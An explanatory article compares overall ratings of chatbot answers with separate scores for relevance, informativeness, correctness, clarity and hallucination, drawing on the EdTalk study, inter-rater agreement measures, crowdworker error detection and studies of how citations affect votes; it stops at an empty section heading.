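# Rating chatbot answers on relevance, informativeness, correctness, clarity and hallucination, compared with one overall rating

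## Overall ratings, separate criteria and the words used for them

An evaluator can give a chatbot's answer an overall rating, which is one judgement of the whole answer, or a factored rating, which is a set of separate scores for several named qualities, called criteria. *The Challenges of Evaluating LLM Applications* (Abeysinghe and Circi, 2024) proposed five criteria for chatbots built on large language models (LLMs): relevance, informativeness, correctness, clarity and hallucination, which means content that the model made up.

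Suppose a visitor asks a town museum's chatbot when the museum opens on Sundays and whether there is a charge. Answer A reads, "We'd love to see you! Doors open at 10 on Sundays and entry is free, which may be why 4,200 people visit us every Sunday." Answer B reads, "Sunday opening: 10:00. No charge." Both answers are right about the opening time and free entry, but the model invented the visitor figure in Answer A.

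An evaluator asked which answer is better can reply only "A" or "B", which is one bit of information. One evaluator picks B after finding no source for the visitor figure in A. Another picks B because it is shorter. Their records are identical, although only the first noticed the fault that the museum would want to fix. An evaluator who likes a friendly tone and checks nothing will pick A.

### The forms a judgement can take

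An overall rating can be a score, such as 4 out of 5, or a preference, where the evaluator chooses the better of two answers. A factored rating gives each criterion its own score, here from 1 to 5. With a checklist, the evaluator answers yes or no to each item instead of using a scale. The table shows all four methods applied to the museum answers. The scores are invented, and a 5 for hallucination means the evaluator found none.

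| Form | What the evaluator decides | Possible record |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | One number per answer | A: 4. B: 4 |
| Overall preference | Which answer is better | A |
| Factored rating | One number per criterion | A: relevance 3, informativeness 5, correctness 3, clarity 5, hallucination 1. B: 5, 5, 5, 4, 5 |
| Checklist | Yes or no to each item | Gives the opening time: A yes, B yes. States the charge: A yes, B yes. Every figure has a source: A no, B yes |

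A five-point overall score has five possible values, so it carries at most 2.3 bits of information. Five such scores, one for each criterion, allow 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 3,125 different profiles, or at most 11.6 bits. Real ratings carry less. If a rater's general impression influences all five scores, which is called the halo effect, the profile is closer to a single score repeated five times.

Researchers usually call this kind of numbered scale a Likert scale. *Text Generation* (2024), a literature review, found that it was the most common way to collect human labels, used in 22 papers. The review adds that such ratings often come without an explanation and do not mark the faulty passage. Splitting the score into separate criteria only partly solves this. A developer who sees a 3 for correctness knows to look for a false statement but still has to find it. A checklist with an item for each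 statement would show which one is false.

A rating scale can also be too short to separate bad texts. *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (2017) describes a reader who gives a badly written weather report the lowest possible score and then meets a worse one. The reader can't score the second report any lower, but could name it as the worse of the two in a direct comparison. This is a reason to compare texts instead of scoring them, but it doesn't affect whether to use separate criteria, since an evaluator can choose the clearer of two answers and then choose the more correct one.

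### Holistic, analytic and atomic rubrics

Much of the vocabulary for choosing between one overall rating and separate ratings comes from teachers, who faced the same choice before chatbots existed. A rubric is the written set of criteria and score descriptions that raters follow. In holistic marking, the marker gives one mark for the whole essay, while in analytic marking they judge each criterion separately. Holistic marking is quicker because it takes one decision per essay, but analytic marks show the student what to work on. *The Use of Holistic versus Analytic Scoring for Large-Scale Assessment of Writing* (Hunter, Jones and Randhawa, 1996) compared the two in a study of student assessment in Saskatchewan.

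*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics in language-model research, keeps both words and uses "atomic" for a finer level. An atomic rubric reduces each criterion to a statement that an answer either meets or fails, so the evaluator never has to judge how far the answer meets it. The survey traces all three levels to education, though many teachers would call a list of yes/no items a checklist and keep the word "rubric" for criteria that describe each level of performance.

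Among the survey's examples, MT-Bench (2023), a set of test conversations in which a language model grades the replies, is holistic. G-Eval (2023), in which a language model scores texts on named dimensions, is analytic, and so is the five-criterion scheme. HealthBench (2025), a test of medical chatbots, is atomic, and 262 physicians wrote its 48,562 criteria for 5,000 medical conversations.

Chen and colleagues set four requirements for a rubric. Its criteria must be explicitly worded, follow a stated structure and be independent of one another, and different evaluators must be able to check each one separately and reproduce the result. A holistic rubric does not qualify, and the survey treats it as a forerunner. Independence is the hardest requirement to meet. For example, the figure of 4,200 museum visitors in answer A is hallucinated and very probably wrong too, so the answer loses points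 for both hallucination and correctness because of one sentence.

The survey argues for separate criteria because a single score doesn't show the reasons behind it, so it can't guide improvements. It also reports contrary results. In one 2026 experiment, on tasks where completeness matters most, judges who used a detailed rubric to give an overall verdict did better than judges who decided item by item, because someone working through small items can miss what the whole answer lacks. The more successful judges still had written criteria, so this result counts against deciding item by item but not against naming criteria. Badly written criteria, however, can make judgments much less accurate. GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench, a test of judging ability, fell from 55.6% with no rubric to 42.9% with carelessly generated rubrics.

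It has also been proved mathematically that, for any fixed, finite list of criteria, there is some true standard of quality that scores on the list don't correlate with. This matters less for the museum, because the proof only shows that a fixed list will fail somewhere across an unlimited range of tasks, and a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours covers a very small part of that range.

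### From essay marking to chatbots

Examiners adopted formal scoring procedures for essays, both holistic and analytic, because marks varied with the marker. According to *(Re)Articulating Writing Assessment*, a history of the field, critics were calling essay tests unreliable as early as 1912, and the College Board, which ran American college entrance examinations, dropped essay tests in 1941 under wartime pressure. Holistic and analytic scoring made essay marks reliable enough to use again.

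In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (1961), Diederich, French and Carlton had 53 readers grade 300 papers by first-year college students on a nine-grade scale, without shared instructions. The readers were English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers and business executives. Every paper received at least five different grades, and 94% received seven, eight or all nine. More than half of the variation was random or peculiar to one reader. In the rest, the researchers found a substantial core of agreement on general merit and five "schools of thought", groups of readers whose grades tended to rise and fall together. Although these schools were kinds of reader, not qualities of an essay, they suggest why people began to name criteria, because readers who disagree about a grade may be weighing different things. The core of agreement gives some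 support to the overall rating.

Researchers in natural language generation, the field that builds programs to write text, arrived at separate criteria independently. According to the 2017 survey, they usually rated fluency and either accuracy or relevance to the input, which correspond roughly to form and content. By 2018 they were using many more criteria. In *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text*, Van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues (2019) reviewed 89 papers from two 2018 conferences and found fluency used 13 times, relevance five times, and clarity, informativeness and correctness three times each. Another 25 criteria appeared only once. Hallucination was not among the criteria that appeared more than once.

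Researchers also disagreed about whether to use separate criteria or one overall rating. Raters often gave very similar scores on different criteria, which suggested that they could not tell the criteria apart, so some researchers concluded that it was simpler to ask about overall quality. Others replied that overall quality is too abstract to measure directly, and preferred separate criteria weighted by their importance to the text's purpose. Van der Lee and colleagues took the second view and advised evaluators to "use separate criteria rather than an overall quality assessment". But they did not expect overall quality to be a simple sum of the criteria, because more fluency may not help the reader once a text is fluent enough, and including every fact can make a text harder to read.

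Abeysinghe and Circi drew many of their criteria from this work and tried them out on EdTalk, a chatbot that answers questions about long education reports. In plain words, the five are:

- Relevance: does the question call for what the answer contains?
- Informativeness: does the answer supply all the facts that the question calls for?
- Correctness: are the answer's claims true?
- Clarity: can the intended reader take the answer in easily?
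- Hallucination: did the model make any of it up?

### Judges, reference answers and retrieval

The rater can also be an LLM judge, a language model instructed to rate answers in any of the forms above. Abeysinghe and Circi gave theirs the question, a set of facts, the chatbot's answer and one criterion at a time. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, analysed 3,334 papers on text generation and found LLM judges in fewer than 1% of those published before 2023 and in 46% of those from 2025. The share using human evaluation fell from 51% in 2020 to 43% in 2025. Only 16% of the 2025 papers reported checking the judge against people.

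Both human and machine raters do better when they can check against a reference answer, which is an answer or a list of facts prepared in advance. For the museum, the list might say that it opens at 10:00 and that entry is free. A list is better than a reference answer in full sentences because raters aren't tempted to mark an answer down for wording the same facts differently.

Many chatbots also search a store of documents before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Circi and Abeysinghe's slides, *Chatbot Evaluation*, describe its two components, a retriever that finds passages related to the question and a language model that answers from them. The retrieved passages also help the evaluator, because a claim they don't support is suspect, but they don't establish whether a claim is true. If a museum changed its hours last month and the stored page is old, an answer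 can match the page and still be wrong.

### Correlation and agreement

Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means the scores have no straight-line relation and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. In the essay study by Diederich and colleagues, the median correlation between readers was .31. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that the two sets have in common, so the scores of a typical pair of readers shared about a tenth of their variation.

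Rank correlation does the same for orderings. Chen and colleagues cite JudgmentBench, a 2026 test built on expert legal work, in which rubric scores had a rank correlation of 0.150 with the quality ranking of the answers and pairwise comparisons had one of 0.908. Rubric scoring did much worse on these legal tasks, but pairwise comparison differs from it both in judging answers as a whole instead of by separate criteria and in comparing answers instead of scoring them. The figures alone therefore cannot show how much of the gap comes from splitting the judgment into criteria.

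LLM judges show a milder version of the same pattern. In 70 papers that Yang and colleagues reviewed by hand, the median correlations between the judges' scores and human scores were moderately high for overall quality but near or below 0.4 for fluency and coherence. Disagreement among the human raters may explain some of the weaker correlations, because it limits how closely a judge can match them.

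Correlation does not measure whether two raters give the same scores. If one rater gives four answers 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a more severe rater gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4, their correlation is a perfect 1 even though they never give the same score. The percentage of identical scores would show this disagreement, but it can also mislead, because raters who each give nearly every answer the same score will often agree by chance.

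Krippendorff's alpha corrects for luck. It compares the disagreement that the raters actually show with the disagreement to expect if someone shuffled all their scores at random among the answers:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

An alpha of 1 means full agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. On a five-point scale, the calculation can count a gap between 1 and 5 as more serious than one between 4 and 5. If it squares each gap, the two raters above get an alpha of 0.71.

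Suppose two raters check ten answers for hallucination, and each flags one answer, but not the same one. They agree on the other eight, or 80%. Their twenty verdicts consist of 18 "no" and 2 "yes", so two verdicts drawn at random from that pool differ 72 times in 380, or 19% of the time. The raters differ 20% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.200/0.189, or about −0.06. Their percentage agreement is high only because they both rarely flag anything.

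Van der Lee and colleagues recommend reporting the percentage agreement between raters alongside a chance-corrected figure, because the percentage is easy to read and chance-corrected figures can rest on restrictive assumptions. Of the 2018 papers in their sample that included a human evaluation, only 12.5% reported any figure for agreement between raters, and most of those figures lay between 0.3 and 0.5.

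## The EdTalk study: one chatbot rated overall and on five criteria

Abeysinghe and Circi tested their five criteria on EdTalk, a chatbot they built to make American education reports accessible to ordinary readers. EdTalk retrieves passages from the reports, and GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, uses them to write the answer. They wanted the chatbot to keep strictly to the reports and make up as little as possible. The study collected both overall preferences and separate scores on the five criteria, so it shows on a small scale what a developer can learn from each kind of rating.

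Five people took part. One wrote 40 questions. An expert and a novice then wrote their own answers, and another expert and another novice rated the chatbot's answers. The experts had worked with the reports for more than two years, while the novices were new to the area but knew some of the content.

### Choosing the questions with Bloom's taxonomy

A chatbot can look good or bad depending on what people ask it, so the question writer used Bloom's taxonomy, which sorts tasks by the kind of thinking they require, to get a range of questions. Krathwohl explains in *A Revision of Bloom's Taxonomy* (2002) that Benjamin Bloom of the University of Chicago wanted to save examiners work by having universities share exam questions, which meant identifying questions that tested the same thing. Bloom's group published the taxonomy in 1956, and a revised version with the level names below followed in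 2001. The museum questions are invented.

| Level | What the task requires | Example for a museum chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Remember | Retrieving a known fact | When do you open on Sundays? |
| Understand | Working out what something means, for example by summarising or explaining it | What does the membership scheme offer? |
| Apply | Using a procedure in a given situation | What would two adults and three children pay on a Saturday? |
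| Analyze | Breaking material into parts and finding how they relate | Which costs in the annual report explain the rise in ticket prices? |
| Evaluate | Judging by criteria or standards | Is membership good value for someone who visits twice a year? |
| Create | Putting elements together into something new | Can you plan a morning visit for a class of ten-year-olds? |

The EdTalk questions covered the first five levels and left out Create.

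Teachers often use the taxonomy to check how varied a test is, and Krathwohl reports that these checks nearly always find too much recall. Test sets for language models are also unbalanced. *ScIRGen* (2025) found that 76% of existing datasets had more than 70% of their content in one or two levels, and *From Remembering to Metacognition* (Zhang, Ying and colleagues, 2025) found that most benchmarks concentrated on remembering and understanding. One of the more balanced sets in *ScIRGen* took its questions from real users, so a developer with a log of real questions could start by sampling from it.

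Deciding which level a given question belongs to is harder. Abeysinghe and Circi keep most of their questions private, but they do print "What challenges did schools face during the pandemic?" This could be a Remember question, because the report contains a list of challenges, or an Understand question, because the answer has to summarise a passage. *RouterArena* (2025) used a language model to sort questions and told it to choose the highest level that applied, while *Beyond Confidence* (2026) told its model to choose the lowest level that fully accounted for the task. Zhang and colleagues counted a label as correct if it was no more than one level out. If all six levels were equally common, random labels would pass that test 44% of the time.

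This matters for EdTalk because Understand and Apply are neighbouring levels, yet people's preferences differed as much as possible between them. Abeysinghe and Circi don't report that a second person checked the labels.

The levels are also a poor guide to difficulty. Krathwohl notes that they overlap, and that explaining something (Understand) can be more complex than carrying out a routine procedure (Apply). *EduEval* (2025), a test of language models for Chinese schools, criticises Bloom's taxonomy for assuming a rigid progression from one level to the next. For a chatbot, the levels are more useful for checking coverage than for predicting which questions will be hard.

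### How the study judged the answers

Abeysinghe and Circi first used BLEURT, a program that scores how similar a text is to a reference text, to compare the chatbot's answers with the two sets of human answers. This comparison is easy to repeat after every change to the chatbot, but the result depends on who wrote the reference. On Apply questions, the chatbot scored 0.44 against the expert's answers and 0.24 against the novice's. The chatbot scored highest on Understand questions in both comparisons, at 0.61 and 0.55 respectively.

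The pandemic question shows another weakness of similarity scores. The expert's answer lists challenges "besides staffing-related ones", and the chatbot's answer does almost the same. Neither describes the staffing problems, although someone asking about the challenges schools faced would presumably want to know about them. Sharing the expert's omission raises the chatbot's similarity score.

Next, people chose between the chatbot's answer and a human one. Abeysinghe and Circi consider this kind of judgement quick and suitable for people without expert knowledge. They don't say who made the choices, but their slides describe the method as showing a user an expert's answer and a chatbot's answer and asking which they prefer.

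Finally, the second expert and novice scored each chatbot answer from 1 to 5 on the five criteria. They had instructions and sample answers with scores of 1, 3 and 5, and decided for themselves what deserved a 2 or a 4. They could consult the reports but couldn't see the human answers. GPT-3.5, the LLM judge, had the same instructions but with an example for every score. Its prompt for correctness defined 1 as wrong compared with the supplied facts, 3 as partly correct and 5 as correct.

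### What the preferences and scores showed

People preferred the chatbot's answer 47% of the time. A developer can see from this that EdTalk did slightly worse than the human writers, but not why. The table shows the preferences for each question type beside the median (middle) scores. Each cell lists the expert's, novice's and LLM judge's medians, in that order. A 5 is the best score on every criterion, including hallucination.

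| Question type | Chatbot preferred | Correctness | Informativeness | Relevance | Clarity | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remember | 31% | 2 / 5 / 4 | 2 / 4 / 3 | 3 / 3 / 4 | 2 / 4 / 5 | 3 / 3 / 5 |
| Understand | 100% | 5 / 3 / 4 | 4 / 3 / 2 | 4 / 2 / 4 | 2 / 2 / 5 | 3 / 2 / 5 |
| Apply | 0% | 3.5 / 4 / 5 | 3.5 / 2.5 / 5 | 3 / 3.5 / 4.5 | 3 / 2.5 / 5 | 2 / 2 / 4 |
| Analyze | 57% | 4 / 4 / 5 | 4 / 4 / 5 | 4 / 5 / 5 | 4 / 4 / 5 | 5 / 5 / 5 |
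| Evaluate | 33% | 2 / 4 / 4 | 3 / 4 / 3 | 3 / 4 / 4 | 4 / 4 / 5 | 1 / 4 / 5 |

The chatbot's Understand answers won every comparison, but the expert and the novice both gave them a median of only 2 for clarity, and medians of 3 and 2 respectively for hallucination. A developer who saw only the preferences would have no reason to change these answers. An unclear answer can still win, either because the human answer is worse or because the reader cares more about something else. In the pandemic example, the chatbot used about 130 words and the expert fewer than 60. The chatbot gave nearly the same list of challenges, added some statistics about mental health services and then repeated the list. A reader might prefer that answer for its statistics and still rate it low for clarity.

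The chatbot lost every comparison on Apply questions, although the novice and the expert gave it mostly middling scores. The novice's five medians average 2.9 for Apply and 2.4 for Understand, and the LLM judge's average 4.7 and 4.0, which is the opposite of what the preferences would suggest. Only the expert's averages, 3.0 and 3.6, match the direction of the preferences. Averaging medians is crude, but it is enough to show that the preferences weren't simply a sum of the five scores.

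All three raters liked the Analyze answers, with every median at 4 or 5. Yet people preferred the chatbot's answer only 57% of the time, perhaps because the human answers were good as well. A developer could find little to fix from these scores.

The Remember answers worried Abeysinghe and Circi most. A retrieval chatbot's main purpose is to find facts in documents, yet the expert gave these answers a median of 2 for correctness, meaning at least half scored 1 or 2. The novice's median for the same answers was 5, so at least half got full marks. The difference is hard to attribute to taste, because both raters could have looked up the facts in the reports.

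One possible explanation is that the expert, who knew the reports well, noticed errors that the novice didn't check for. Another is that the two agreed about the facts but disagreed about how to score a partly correct answer. *Can Large Language Models Make the Grade?* (2024) somewhat supports the second explanation. In that study, qualified teachers marked school pupils' short answers as correct or incorrect and agreed 87% of the time. When they disagreed, the pupil had typically given some of the right information but left out something important or added something extra or inaccurate.

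People chose the chatbot's Remember answers only 31% of the time, which fits the expert's scores better than the novice's. But they might have chosen the human answers for other reasons, so this doesn't confirm that the chatbot got its facts wrong.

The raters also disagreed widely on hallucination in the Evaluate answers, where the expert's median was 1, the novice's 4 and the LLM judge's 5. The criterion's wording may partly explain this. It is phrased as whether the answer is hallucinated, so a "yes" would be bad even though a high score is good. The novice's medians for Evaluate were 4 on all five criteria. That could reflect a halo effect, but medians don't show whether the novice gave each answer the same score on all five.

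### How far the two people agreed

Abeysinghe and Circi used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how much the two human raters agreed. An alpha of 0 means agreement no better than chance. The right-hand column shows the raters' disagreement as a share of the disagreement expected by chance.

| Criterion | Alpha | Disagreement compared with chance |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.52 | 48% |
| Relevance | 0.31 | 69% |
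| Hallucination | 0.31 | 69% |
| Informativeness | 0.18 | 82% |
| Correctness | 0.12 | 88% |

The EdTalk raters agreed least on correctness and most on clarity, even though correctness can be checked and clarity sounds more subjective. The teachers in *Can Large Language Models Make the Grade?* reached 0.75 on Cohen's kappa, another measure that corrects for chance. Their task was easier, with two possible marks instead of five, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that people can agree about correctness much better than the EdTalk raters did.

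The low agreement makes some of the EdTalk diagnosis much weaker. The finding that Understand answers are unclear is fairly solid, since both people gave low scores on the criterion where they agreed most. The finding that Remember answers are often wrong comes from one person's scores on the criterion where the two agreed least. A developer should check those answers against the reports before rebuilding the search system. The developers could use the five scores, unlike the 47% figure, to decide where to look for faults, but the scores didn't establish that all of those faults were real.

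Ratings with a low alpha can still be useful. *Developing and Refining a Multidimensional Taxonomy of Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2026) describes how two raters sorted 104 app reviews, and one used the "not applicable" label much more often than the other. This consistent difference affected their kappa. The paper advises looking at percentage agreement, which van der Lee and colleagues also recommend, as well as how often raters used each category and why they disagreed. Abeysinghe and Circi report only alpha, and they don't say whether their version treated larger gaps between scores as more serious disagreements.

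The EdTalk study reports that the expert was generally stricter. Averaged over all 25 cells, the median ratings were 3.2 for the expert, 3.5 for the novice and 4.4 for the LLM judge. But the expert's median was lower than the novice's in only 10 cells. It was the same in nine and higher in six, four of them for Understand questions. Adjusting the expert's ratings by a fixed amount would therefore leave much of the disagreement in place.

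### The limits of 40 questions and two raters

Abeysinghe and Circi don't report how many questions there were of each type. The groups were probably unequal, because a simple average of the five preference percentages is 44.2%, not 47%. If people compared the answers to each question once, there were at least 13 Remember questions (31% is 4 out of 13), seven Analyze questions (57% is 4 out of 7) and three Evaluate questions, which leaves at most 17 for Understand and Apply together.

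Chance can have a large effect in groups this small. Four wins out of 13 has a 95% confidence interval from about 9% to 61%, so EdTalk might be as good as the human writers on Remember questions. The difference between Understand and Apply is harder to attribute to chance, but how much harder depends on the group sizes. If there were eight questions of each type and eight wins fell at random among the 16, all eight would land in the same group about once in 6,400 tries. With three questions of each type and three wins, that would happen once in ten tries. Abeysinghe and Circi report no significance tests.

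The guidelines that Abeysinghe and Circi cite recommend at least 100 questions, at least four expert raters and 10 to 60 ordinary users. EdTalk had 40 questions, one expert rater and one novice. With only one rater of each kind, we can't tell whether the two disagreed because their expertise differed or because any two people would have disagreed. Abeysinghe and Circi recommend using more raters with a wider range of expertise, and warn that the same people might give different scores if the order or wording of the questionnaire changed.

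The LLM judge's scores don't help settle the disagreements. GPT-3.5 was scoring its own answers, and models tend to rate their own answers higher. Its median for clarity was 5 on every question type, even for the Understand answers that both people found unclear. It scored lower than both of them only once, with a 2 for the informativeness of Understand answers. GPT-3.5 is also an old model by 2026 standards, so its scores are weak evidence of what current judges can do.

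The study isn't a clean comparison of overall and factored ratings either, because the preferences were between the chatbot and a human writer, while the five scores were for the chatbot's answer alone. A single overall score from 1 to 5 for that answer would have allowed a fairer comparison, but nobody gave one. Sorting the questions by type also provided some of the insight that might be credited to the criteria. The preferences alone ranged from 0% to 100% across the types, which is enough for a developer to see that the Apply questions should come first.

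Abeysinghe and Circi didn't report changing EdTalk and rating it again, so it's unknown whether the scores would have helped them improve it. They could have started with the instructions that EdTalk gave GPT-3.5, which they print in an appendix. The model was told to check whether the retrieved facts could support an answer. If it had no such facts, it had to reason its way to an answer, and "otherwise" it had to reply only that it didn't know. Read literally, this means the model should answer when it lacks the facts and refuse when it has them. This may have encouraged it to make things up, and both people did give the Apply answers a median of 2 for hallucination. Abeysinghe and Circi could have tested this with little effort by rewriting the instruction and scoring the new answers.

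## What an overall preference leaves out

Separate criteria are worth the extra work only if overall ratings miss faults that matter. The EdTalk study couldn't settle this because it had no plain overall score. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, collected both kinds of rating on the same answers. The models they tested are now obsolete, and the error rates are of little use for judging chatbots in 2026, but the study is mainly about how people rate.

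### Ten kinds of error and one overall score

The researchers gathered 900 outputs for three tasks: summarising news articles, writing product descriptions and answering how-to questions. Four language models wrote most of them, and the rest were reference texts that came with the datasets. One group of crowdworkers marked each output yes or no for ten types of error:

- harmful content
- poor grammar or spelling
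- claiming to do things a chatbot can't do
- repetition
- refusing a reasonable request
- ignoring instructions about format or length
- irrelevance
- factual error
- inconsistency, which here means misrepresenting something in the request, such as a figure in the article to summarise
- self-contradiction

A different group gave each output an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

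Hosking and colleagues then used a Lasso regression to estimate how much each error lowered the overall score. An ordinary regression starts from a baseline score and subtracts a weight for each error present. Lasso adds a penalty for large weights, so an error type that barely improves the prediction gets a weight of zero. In its usual form it chooses the weights w that minimise

½ × (mean squared prediction error) + α × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₁₀|)

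The researchers set α to 0.01. Refusal got the largest weight. Factual error and inconsistency got much smaller weights, so a false statement lowered an output's overall score far less than a refusal did.

Four error types got no weight, including harmful content and poor grammar. These were also the rarest, and Lasso shrinks the weights of rare errors most. Assuming the regression uses yes/no marks, an error that appears in a share p of the outputs and is unrelated to the other errors has its weight reduced by α / (p(1 − p)), where α is the penalty strength. For an error in 1% of outputs, the reduction is about one point. Raters could have taken a full point off every harmful answer and the regression would still have given harmful content no weight.

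The same arithmetic strengthens the main result. Refusals appeared in about 1.9% of outputs and factual errors in 6%, so the penalty reduced the weight for refusal by roughly 0.54 points and the weight for factual error by only 0.18. Refusal still ranked first despite the larger reduction.

The overall raters may have missed the false statements, or noticed them and not minded much. The instructions make the first explanation more likely, because the error group had to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, while the overall group only had to imagine asking the question and say how happy they would be with the reply. Either way, a developer who saw only the overall scores would have little warning of the false statements.

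A third possibility is that the error marks were unreliable. Chance-corrected agreement between raters was 0.94 for refusal but 0.64 for factual error. If raters marked the wrong outputs as false, the regression would underestimate how much a real falsehood lowers the overall rating.

The raters who marked errors also gave overall scores, which matched the error marks more closely than the other group's scores did. Hosking and colleagues conclude that the list of errors primed the raters. Some of the closer match is probably due to the same person making both judgements, but the list may also have changed the ranking. Raters who hadn't seen it gave Falcon 40B an average of 3.79 and MPT 30B 3.76, while those who had seen it gave Falcon 3.66 and MPT 3.77. These margins are small, but Falcon misrepresented the request in 8.1% of its outputs, compared with 3.1% for MPT.

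### When raters mark down facts for being off topic

Some pairs deliberately included an output that the same model had written for a different request. It is as if a visitor asked a museum's chatbot when the museum opens and it replied, correctly, that the car park has 60 spaces. Raters scored the mismatched output lower more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention.

The raters were right to mark these outputs as irrelevant and inconsistent with the request, and not to mark them down for repetition, refusal or formatting. But they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, even though neither depends on what the user asked. The instructions had told them to judge facts "regardless of what the request said".

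Hosking and colleagues suspect a halo effect, in which raters' first impressions of an answer influence their scores on individual criteria. If the car park answer received a low correctness score, the museum's developer would look for a false statement that isn't there. The researchers suggest precise instructions, several examples and trained raters, but expect some ambiguity to remain.

### How a confident tone hides errors

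The last experiment tested whether an answer's tone affects how many errors people find. Hosking and colleagues generated 1,500 new outputs, some with a hidden instruction to sound cautious, assertive, simple or complex. Separate groups of crowdworkers gave overall scores, marked errors, and rated how assertive and complex each output was. The researchers checked 300 outputs for each error type themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table shows how often each group reported a factual error, leaving out refusals.

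| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers | Crowdworkers' rate as a share of researchers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Sound assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Use simple words | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Use complex words | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest factual errors in the assertive outputs, but the researchers found about twice as many errors in those as in the cautious ones. Inconsistency followed a similar pattern. The researchers' percentages probably come from only 50 to 60 outputs per tone, so the rise from 20.3% to 24.6% could come from just two outputs. The researchers were also testing their own hypothesis, so they weren't neutral judges. Even so, the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large for small samples to explain.

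Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality scores, so the two shared about 46% of their variation. This doesn't show that confidence raised the scores, because better answers may also sound more confident. The form also asked raters how "assertive and persuasive" an output was, and calling an output persuasive is close to praising it. The hidden instructions provide somewhat better evidence, since cautious outputs got the lowest overall scores and assertive ones scored slightly above the baseline. But the instruction to be cautious changed more than tone, as it also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%.

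These results count against overall ratings, but also against careless factored ratings. The crowdworkers who missed the errors had a separate question about factual accuracy and instructions to look up the facts, so asking about correctness helps only if raters actually check.

### Citations that people don't open

Chatbots that search the web can cite a source beside each claim, which should make checking easier. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied whether people's votes depend on what the sources contain. People put their own questions to two anonymous chatbots on the researchers' public website and voted for the better answer. The site collected more than 12,000 votes in seven weeks.

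The researchers analysed the votes with a Bradley–Terry model, a common way of turning wins and losses into ratings. Each chatbot has a strength, s. The model can also include a difference d between the two answers, such as how many more citations one has:

probability that A wins = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + γd))

The coefficient γ describes how votes vary with that feature, after allowing for the chatbots' strengths. If γ is 0, the feature is unrelated to the votes. If γ is 0.29 and the chatbots are equally strong, an answer with one more unit of the feature wins 57% of the time.

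For about 800 conversations, a language model split the answers into claims and compared each claim with the page cited for it. The coefficient for the association with votes was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant association with votes, so voters didn't reliably mark answers down for them. Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations. An answer with more citations of any kind probably makes more claims, and voters may have liked the fuller content.

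Experiments give stronger evidence that citations themselves impress people. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) presented AI search answers to a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. Reference links increased trust and willingness to share the answer, and invalid links had as much effect as valid ones.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask their own questions and gave them answers with relevant citations, random citations or none. Relevant citations raised trust the most, but random ones raised it too. Participants checked citations in only 193 of 1,976 cited answers, and checking meant only hovering over a number to see the web address. Answers whose random citations they checked got an average trust score of 7.55 out of 10, about the same as the 7.73 for answers without citations. Checking may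 have removed the added trust, or people may have been more likely to check answers they already doubted.

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has collected more than 20,000 votes comparing answers to questions about scientific literature. Voters tended to favor answers with supporting citations (coefficient 0.155) and to reject those with irrelevant or contradicting ones (−0.154). The number of citations hardly mattered (0.039, compared with 0.209 in Search Arena).

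The voters are the most obvious explanation. SciArena's initial votes came from 102 researchers who had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and had an hour's training. They may have recognised a paper from its authors and year without opening it, which few people could do with a web address. The answers also differed, because Zhao and colleagues removed bold text, bullet points and other formatting, and gave both models the same retrieved papers. With less variation in appearance and sources, voters had more reason to compare content.

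The two teams also classified citations differently, since Zhao and colleagues put irrelevant and contradicting citations in one category. This difference alone probably can't explain the opposite signs, because neither kind of citation had a significant negative coefficient in Search Arena. Nobody has yet varied these conditions one at a time. Showing SciArena's plain answers to ordinary users would help separate the effect of expertise from the effect of formatting.

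A reanalysis complicates the claim that the researchers were checking sources. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) examined 12,249 SciArena votes and 169 votes from ResearchQA, another set of scientific questions. It separated the number of citations from their diversity, which is highest when an answer spreads its citations evenly over many sources. An answer that cites one paper ten times has a diversity of 0 bits, while one citing four papers once each has a diversity of 2 bits.

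In the SciArena votes, one standard deviation more diversity went with a 1.8-point higher chance of winning, and one standard deviation more citations went with a 3.5-point lower chance. The researchers who voted seem to have liked a range of sources and disliked repeated citations. However, Zhao and colleagues found a slightly positive coefficient for the number of citations in votes from the same site, which shows how much such coefficients depend on what else is in the model.

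In ResearchQA, voters also penalised answers whose numbered citations didn't match the reference list, by 10.1 points per standard deviation. A careful reader can see that mismatch without opening a source. Hou and colleagues didn't measure whether the sources supported the claims, so their results don't show how closely voters read the sources. The researchers point out that preference studies often leave the criteria unspecified, and suggest giving even expert voters tools that show the relevant passages and a rubric for citations.

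The four language models that Hou and colleagues tested as judges did not strongly penalize mismatched citations, even though the prompt asked them to consider "appropriate use of citations" before choosing the better answer. Naming a criterion in the prompt evidently doesn't guarantee that it affects the overall verdict.

### Length, formatting and votes

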